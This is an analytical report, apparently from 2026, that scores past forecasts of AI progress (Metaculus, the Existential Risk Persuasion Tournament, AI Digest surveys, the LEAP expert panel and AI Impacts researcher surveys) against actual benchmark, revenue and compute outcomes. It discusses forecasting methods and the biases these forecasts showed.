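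Mühlbacher also questioned how to interpret Prieto's finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each total of two fair dice would beat a uniform guess on only 67% of rolls, because only totals from 5 to 9 are more likely than the 1 in 11 that a uniform guess gives each total. Prieto replied that forecasters who have a better starting point than a uniform guess should be judged against that, but had assumed that nothing better was available for these questions.

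Their main disagreement was about whether the bias on benchmarks would last. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but thought forecasters had probably learned from the experience. Metaculus then opened a question on whether its forecasters would keep underestimating benchmark progress. Prieto put much less weight on the bias in the other categories because they had fewer questions and the GPU price spike was temporary.

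An earlier, smaller series of AI questions on Metaculus, from late 2019 and early 2020, somewhat supports this caution. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered the questions. They averaged 1.766 on the 11 resolved questions about quantities, with no evidence of bias, but 11 questions are too few to compare categories.

### Whether Metaculus beats chance on AI

In early 2023, Metaculus scored all its resolved AI questions, 64 about events and 88 about quantities. It was responding to a claim, made in an earlier analysis, that its Community Prediction was close to random on AI events. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Its Brier score in that analysis was 0.237, compared with the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

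Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset of the questions, and that the community's score on all 64 was 0.207. The weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Metaculus also ran a simulation in which each event occurred with exactly the probability the community gave it, and the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus concluded that the data were not enough to show that the community was badly calibrated, let alone near chance.

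The simulation tested calibration, but the dispute was about skill. Against a constant 50%, a score of 0.207 is a skill of 0.17, and 0.182 is a skill of 0.27. The historical rate of such events is a harder baseline. If, say, 35% of them happened, always answering 35% would score 0.23, and the community's skill against that would be about 0.09. Metaculus was therefore right that luck probably doesn't explain its record, but the community's advantage was modest, as critics said.

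The crowd did better on quantities. The Community Prediction had a continuous ranked probability score (the version of the Brier score for quantities) of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a uniform guess, which gives it a skill of 0.44. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse, at 0.103. It makes forecasts more confident to correct for people's usual caution, but the crowd was already overconfident on the AI questions where its forecasts were worst.

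These scores show that forecasts of AI quantities were informative, but not whether the technical ones were more informative than the others, because Metaculus did not split the scores by subject. As Prieto noted, Metaculus's record on AI was still worse than its average for all questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

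The organisers published a first check of the results in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had badly underestimated AI. The table below shows the median probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

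| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A 2.3% forecast for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. However, the four outcomes are not independent evidence, because language models improved faster than participants expected and this raised results on all four. Calibrated forecasters would sometimes make a cluster of errors like this, but in the Metaculus tournament, different people forecasting older benchmarks also expected too little progress.

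Experts gave the AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

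Individual participants beat neither the no-change baseline nor the trend baseline. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, perhaps slightly better than the no-change baseline but not better than the trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The comparison does not show that simple rules beat people on AI, because it pools AI with nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. On the MATH benchmark, for example, a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate.

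The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So the participants did not always underestimate new technology, and they made large errors even on narrow questions with published answers.

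### AI questions other than benchmarks

The tournament also asked about the money and hardware behind AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared the answers with estimates by Epoch AI. For the cost of computing in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before forecasting ended. If that estimate is right, the cost had passed the superforecasters' median for 2024 while the tournament was still running.

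They had little chance of knowing this, because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4. Much of the error came from underestimating current costs. Some teams wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. A forecast of $35 million looks bold from that starting point. On a log scale, it captured about 70% of the rise to Epoch AI's estimate of about $60 million for 2023 (ln(3.5) ÷ ln(6) = 0.70).

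Participants also expected growth in spending on the largest training run to slow sharply. For 2024 to 2050, superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6% to 11% a year and experts' implied 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range, based on the historical trend, was 34% to 91%. Their reasons included cost-cutting at large technology companies, a shortage of training data, and the view that the historical growth could not last. Those who expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies and the value AI would create.

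Forecasts of hardware prices had the same problem with starting values. Participants forecast the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed at the end of 2024. Hadshar (2023) reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of what a dollar could already buy was outside participants' 90% interval. Some participants had used old data and unknowingly forecast future prices above current ones. Part of the gap may be because the question asked for retail prices, while large companies pay less.

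Another question was about efficiency, measured by how much less computing it takes to train a system to a fixed standard on ImageNet. Superforecasters' range for 2024 to 2030 implied that efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch AI's range for past progress in computer vision was 2.2 to 5.6 a year. Participants noted that the question's official source is rarely updated, so the recorded result could show slow progress even if the technology improves quickly.

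XPT forecasters underestimated spending and hardware progress, as they did benchmark progress, while forecasters in the Metaculus tournament overestimated progress in compute. The errors probably went in opposite directions because the questions covered different things under the heading of compute, mostly general supercomputers and consumer GPU prices in the Metaculus tournament and the cost of training AI in the XPT.

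The AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were all technical, covering benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress. Questions about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of software in US GDP resolve in 2030. The XPT is well designed for comparing technical and societal forecasts about AI, because the same people answered both kinds of question, but so far it has results only for the technical forecasts.

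### Broad questions and long-run views

Participants' answers to the broadest questions were inconsistent, which can be seen without waiting for the outcomes. In a survey at the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Experts gave 16% and 10%. Any such year before 2070 also comes before 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. Hadshar also reported that about 26% of superforecasters thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Forecasts of benchmark scores were wrong by a wide margin, but those errors could be seen only once the scores were known.

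The same survey had separate questions on the technology and its effects. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has similarly profound effects. That was more than three times their figure for explosive growth. Experts gave 25% for AGI and 16% for explosive growth. Both groups thought that AGI might well not lead to explosive growth, and neither group's view can be tested yet.

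The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Skill at near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones, or 38 questions, many of them about events that almost everyone considered unlikely, may be too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialists were much more worried than superforecasters about AI in the long run, and that four months of debate did not materially change either group's views.

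More evidence will take time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The last of the 69 Metaculus questions that Prieto scored came due in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so those questions mostly test forecasts about AI from before the public used it widely. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

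## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Two newer surveys asked the same people to forecast both AI's technical progress and its effects on society, and many of the results are already known. AI Digest, a website that tracks and explains AI progress, ran one with the AI Futures Project at the end of 2024 and repeated it a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on threats to humanity, runs the other and has surveyed a panel roughly every month since June 2025.

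### The 2025 AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported that the first AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. So few respondents would have underestimated AI out of general scepticism.

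The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified tests AI on fixing real bugs in software projects, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The table gives the share of the forecast change both on the logarithmic scales described earlier (log-odds for percentages) and in plain units.

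| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share, log scale | Share, plain units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 |
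| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 3.35 | 6.6 |

Epoch AI concluded that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on real-world effects. It considered revenue the most striking miss, with the actual figure almost double the forecast.

On the logarithmic scale, though, the revenue forecast was about as good as some of the benchmark forecasts. Respondents foresaw two-thirds of the growth in revenue, three-quarters of the progress on OSWorld and only half of the progress on Cybench. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by more than they underestimated revenue growth. In plain dollars, they foresaw a smaller share of the growth in revenue than of the progress on any benchmark, so whether Epoch AI's reading holds depends on the scale. Many respondents forecast revenue by extending its growth of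 two to three times a year, which favours the logarithmic scale.

The forecast of public concern was the clear failure. Respondents expected concern to quadruple or more, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer. But the actual change was only a quarter of a percentage point, or two or three people in a poll of a thousand. Epoch AI suspected that many respondents picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%. Even a forecast of 1% would have had a share of 1.9, so almost any round number would have scored badly. This one question accounts for most of the apparent gap between the technical and societal forecasts.

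### Outdated starting values

Several starting values were already out of date when people answered. The survey gave Cybench's best score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The revenue figure used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, and Epoch AI put the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Different starting values change the shares considerably:

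| Question | Starting value in the first table | Share | Alternative starting value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 1.44 | 62% | 1.58 |
| Cybench | 35% | 0.52 | 45% | 0.40 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 0.99 | 24% | 0.96 |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | 0.66 | $6.4 billion | 0.59 |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 3.35 | 0.45% | 4.56 |

The best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of December 2024 was 62%. Public concern averaged 0.45% from March to December 2024, compared with 0.38% from September to December.

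Outdated starting figures account for a similar share of the misses on Cybench, a technical forecast, and revenue, a societal one. If respondents had started from 45% on Cybench and expected the same rise in log-odds, their median forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%, closing almost half of the gap to the actual result. If they had started from $6.4 billion in revenue and expected the same 3.4-fold growth, they would have forecast about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap.

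OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

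The results were uncertain too. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% on OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which lowered the share from 0.85 to 0.73. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from the start and end of the year come from different tests. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Two newer models had not been tested, and if they had beaten Gemini, the forecast would have been too low.

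### Why respondents missed

On Cybench, some respondents did not extend the trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because such scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train their models for the benchmark, and scores to approach 90% as they had on earlier benchmarks. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

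Epoch AI suggested that forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from. For revenue, however, extrapolating from the survey's own figures gives a better forecast than respondents made. The survey listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, growth by a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Sixteen more months at that pace gives $18.2 billion for the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $0.1 billion in September 2023, and a projection put it at $1 billion by the end of 2024, which would give about $6.3 billion a year later. With xAI unchanged at $0.1 billion, the total is about $25 billion, a share of 0.89 compared with the respondents' 0.66. The trend can be drawn in other ways, but respondents seem to have expected growth to slow, and it did not.

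Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and between 111 and 149 did so on each question. These intervals give Epoch AI's reading more support. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%, close to the intended 80%. The share was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. Because everyone was forecasting the same revenue result, one surprising year could have produced the 58%, so it is weak evidence that people are generally overconfident about revenue.

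### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. At the time, OpenAI rated each model's risk before safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four categories.

| Category | Starting rating | Rating in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
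| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Unresolved |

These questions depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities, because OpenAI has to test for an ability, decide that it meets the threshold and publish the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this scheme and stopped rating persuasion. It said it would handle the risk through rules for how its models behave and limits on their use in political campaigns. The persuasion question therefore had no answer, however persuasive later models became. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved, because OpenAI had given two models medium ratings.

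The new scheme also covered biological and chemical threats differently, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected this question to be unresolvable as well. However, the organisers counted it as a yes in the final results. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 appeared to meet the old standard for a high rating, which required that a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knew, that the first was unlikely, but they underestimated the likelihood of the second.

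On the three resolved questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Without the disputed question, the score improves to 0.14. Three questions are too few to judge skill well, but the difference shows how much a forecaster's record on institutional questions can depend on one decision by the organisers.

### Who did well, and the 2026 survey

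Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the benchmarks is therefore no reason to prefer 2030 to a later date. The AI Futures Project noted that a naive reading would put AI on course for human-level machines in 2030, because respondents were about right on the benchmarks and 2030 was their median date.

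Three of the project's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, where the rise was slower. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. This suggests that skill can carry over between technical and societal questions, though three people are a tiny sample.

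The survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up work). Its questions run to the end of the year, so the organisers can't settle most of them until early 2027.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose definition of AGI appeared earlier, is due to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

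People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers less weight to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute pays for participation and gives prizes for accuracy. The questions fall into five groups:

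- inputs, such as investment and electricity
- capabilities, such as benchmark scores
- adoption, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI
- impacts, such as changes in employment
- scenarios, which combine many outcomes into a picture of slow, moderate or rapid progress.

Panellists give a probability for each event. For a quantity, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, but sometimes only a single number. Published data settle most questions, and a later survey of the panel settles a few.

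The table lists the LEAP forecasts that have come due or that events have already overtaken. One revenue forecast is by superforecasters, and all the other forecasts are the experts' medians.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | 0.61 |
| AI-assisted work hours, 2025 | 2% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.66 |
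| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 19% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 | At most 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 | At most 0.42 |
| 80% task time horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | At most 1.13 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | About $30 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | At most 0.91 |

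The results for work hours and revenue, and the September 2026 FrontierMath score, come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress.

In four of the six rows, the result passed or nearly passed the forecast before the forecast's date arrived. A forecast for 2027 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026, as soon as the real figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of 2027. An early tally will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than the final one, even if the forecasters made both kinds of mistake equally often.

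### Two forecasts that came due

The FrontierMath and work-hours forecasts for 2025 avoid this problem because their target dates have passed. They also allow a close comparison between a technical and a societal question, since the same panel forecast both for the same year, only a few months before the results. The experts predicted 61% of the change on FrontierMath and 66% of the change in work hours.

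The experts' stated uncertainty was about equally good for technical progress and for effects on society. The median expert gave a 25% chance that FrontierMath scores would exceed 41.3% and a 25% chance that AI would assist more than 6% of work hours. The results were 40.7% and 5.7%. Both were near the top of the range to which the experts gave a 50% chance.

However, the starting value for work hours was probably wrong. The panel saw an estimate of 2% for 2024, from an early version of a study based on a national survey. The study's researchers later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. From 4.1%, the experts' 4% was a forecast of no change, and its share is about −0.07. If they had known the revised midpoint and still expected the figure to double, they would have forecast 8.2% and overshot, with a share of 2.1. The 5.7% for 2025 also falls within the revised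 range for 2024. So although the forecast missed by less than two points, we can't tell whether the experts understood how fast use was growing.

Some panellists pointed out a deeper problem with counting hours of AI-assisted work. If AI cuts a five-hour task to half an hour, the survey could count either half an hour or five hours. If AI eliminates the task, the survey could count none. Murphy and colleagues reported that some experts thought measured use could therefore level off or fall while AI's impact grew. Benchmark scores also have errors, but smaller ones. On FrontierMath, for instance, o3 scored about 19% in Epoch AI's tests, after scoring 24% in OpenAI's own.

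The best score on FrontierMath rose in jumps. It was 19% when the experts answered, reached 29% in August 2025 and stayed there until at least 10 November, when Murphy and colleagues published. The median forecast of 31% looked excellent then, but seven weeks later it was ten points too low. One panellist had noted that the record was rising by about five points every couple of months. Extending that pace from April to December gives about 40%, so a simple trend was more accurate than the median, as it was for company revenue. Experts with lower forecasts had argued that the steepest part of the curve had passed or that suitable training data was scarce.

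The AI Digest respondents forecast 40% for the same date, about six months before the panel forecast 31%. The respondents were more accurate despite the longer horizon, perhaps because they had higher expectations for AI, although the two groups that forecast before and after o3 had been wrong in opposite directions.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The later FrontierMath forecasts were much too low. The median expert expected a score of 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, with a 25% chance of more than 93% by the end of 2030. The public expected only 38% by 2027 and 50% by 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. The same panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of at least substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and Todd reported that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

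LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on its hardest problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. Todd put the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would lower the share in the table to at most 0.30.

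The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The benchmark was a narrow question with an exact answer, but a reader commenting on the institute's post explained that its small size made the score volatile. It had only 15 problems, and when the panel answered, the best models had each solved one. A score of 14% meant about two problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth almost seven points, so a single new model could overtake a forecast for five years ahead. The earlier models had also solved different problems, three in total, so GPT-5.2 was a smaller advance on what AI could already do than the scores suggest.

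The forecast for task time horizons was less prone to this kind of problem. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR announced a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. On a logarithmic scale, this was about 90% of the increase that experts had forecast over eight months, and it came within three weeks of the survey opening.

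Experts also gave 2030 as the median year for reaching eight hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two answers implied about one doubling every three years after 2026. The recent pace had been one every three to four months, which would have taken AI from 3.1 hours to eight by about October 2026. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they didn't check that their answers were consistent.

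Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd does not give the superforecasters' starting figure, so the share in the table uses combined revenue at the end of 2025, which includes a small amount from xAI. If revenue kept growing after July, the final share will be lower than 0.91. Even so, this forecast was more accurate than the panel's benchmark forecasts, perhaps because the forecasters made it later, after seeing revenue nearly quintuple in a year.

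### Todd's scoring

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the 18 months. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts did so to a lesser degree. He thought leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. His ranking is rough because it mixes technical and societal forecasts and does not score each group on the same questions.

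Two of his own five formal forecasts, for the benchmarks FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. The other three, for the time horizon, work hours and revenue, were still within the range he had given, though he thought that his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 might prove too high.

One of Todd's misses may be smaller than he reported. He dated his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath to the end of 2026, but the panel answered for the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was for 2025, it was about nine percentage points too low instead of more than sixty.

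Todd gave two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Thinking in points leads forecasters to expect too little progress on benchmarks with low scores. Todd said he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

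Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Because GDP and employment change slowly, this is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

### A question settled by the panel's opinion

No published figure can settle LEAP's scenario questions. In one, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

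A blogger writing as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that this confused three different questions. One asks how likely rapid progress is, another how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, and the third what fraction of the panel will pick it. The answers can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the panel will recognise it with a probability of 90%, and if it doesn't, the panel will still pick "rapid" with a probability of 20%. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

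0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

For the fraction, suppose the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it were not. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the expected number choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21, a little over a third of the panel. That is the best answer under squared error, which the organisers used to score forecasts. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 13 members, because that outcome is more likely. Hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% means.

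The institute corrected its wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected text also appears in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Its researchers defended the format, arguing that a question about the panel's opinion can be scored, whereas experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Asking about other people's answers also separates a forecast from the forecaster's own stubbornness. The researchers added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the rest. titotal suggested also asking for a direct probability and keeping the questions about the panel for scoring.

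Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard thought very unlikely. If Bouchard is right, every option offered to the experts assumed considerable progress, and the question may have pushed their answers upwards.

The panel's later question about AGI asks how likely a majority of the panel is to agree, which avoids the confusion between a probability and a fraction. The experts' answers still combine their view of the technology with their prediction of how their colleagues will judge it.

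## Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first round is ten years old, so many of its forecasts can now be checked.

AI Impacts invites people to take its surveys if they recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The next two rounds had 738 and 2,778 respondents (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2024 round had 1,580, according to the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

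Respondents know the technology, but few have much practice at forecasting. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

### How the survey arrives at a year

Most of the timing questions are about when a task will be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it if it chose to. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

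Grace and her colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year. They average the respondents' probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Grace and colleagues reported that two ways of asking researchers the same question in 2023 gave very different dates, though they should give similar ones. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so the published dates combine the two.

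Averaging can also hide disagreement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers from 2023. Many respondents put the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100 close to 0%, and many others put it close to 100%, so the average describes hardly anyone's opinion.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey included 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a history essay. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded them six and a half years later. He used the answers of respondents who had named years, and looked at what they had expected within five and a half years because a feasible task could still take a year to build. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32, and estimated that the experts had expected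 about nine.

He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, and forecasts below 10% up to 10%. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10%. This gave 24 milestones a forecast of 10%, seven a forecast of 50%, and one a forecast of 90%. The milestone at 90% was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not done.

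The Brier score was 0.19 at first. After readers disputed some of the grades, he changed two. He had counted the video game StarCraft II as a success, but the best AI had beaten 99.8% of players, not the very best. He had counted explaining the moves of a game-playing AI as a failure, but readers pointed out that ChatGPT could explain chess moves. The total stayed at ten, but the score worsened to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The other milestone had a 10% forecast, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.80 ÷ 32 = 0.025 to the average.

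Other grades were just as debatable. He decided that AI could not yet write a good high school history essay, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays below-average marks. If he had counted the essay as a success, the score would have risen to 0.24, only slightly better than the score for always answering 50%.

Even a score of 0.21 is only modestly good. Someone who knew that AI would meet ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. That baseline is demanding, since nobody knew the total in 2016, and rounding down probably worsened the experts' score. There is also some evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the milestones. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter also worsened the score, to between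 0.26 and 0.29.

### A more favourable reading, and a second survey

Alexander gave the most enthusiastic assessment of the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, where he called the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling". For each milestone, he compared the year by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of success with the year he judged that AI had succeeded. He found that six forecasts were too early and six too late, and that only Angry Birds fell outside the range the experts considered likely.

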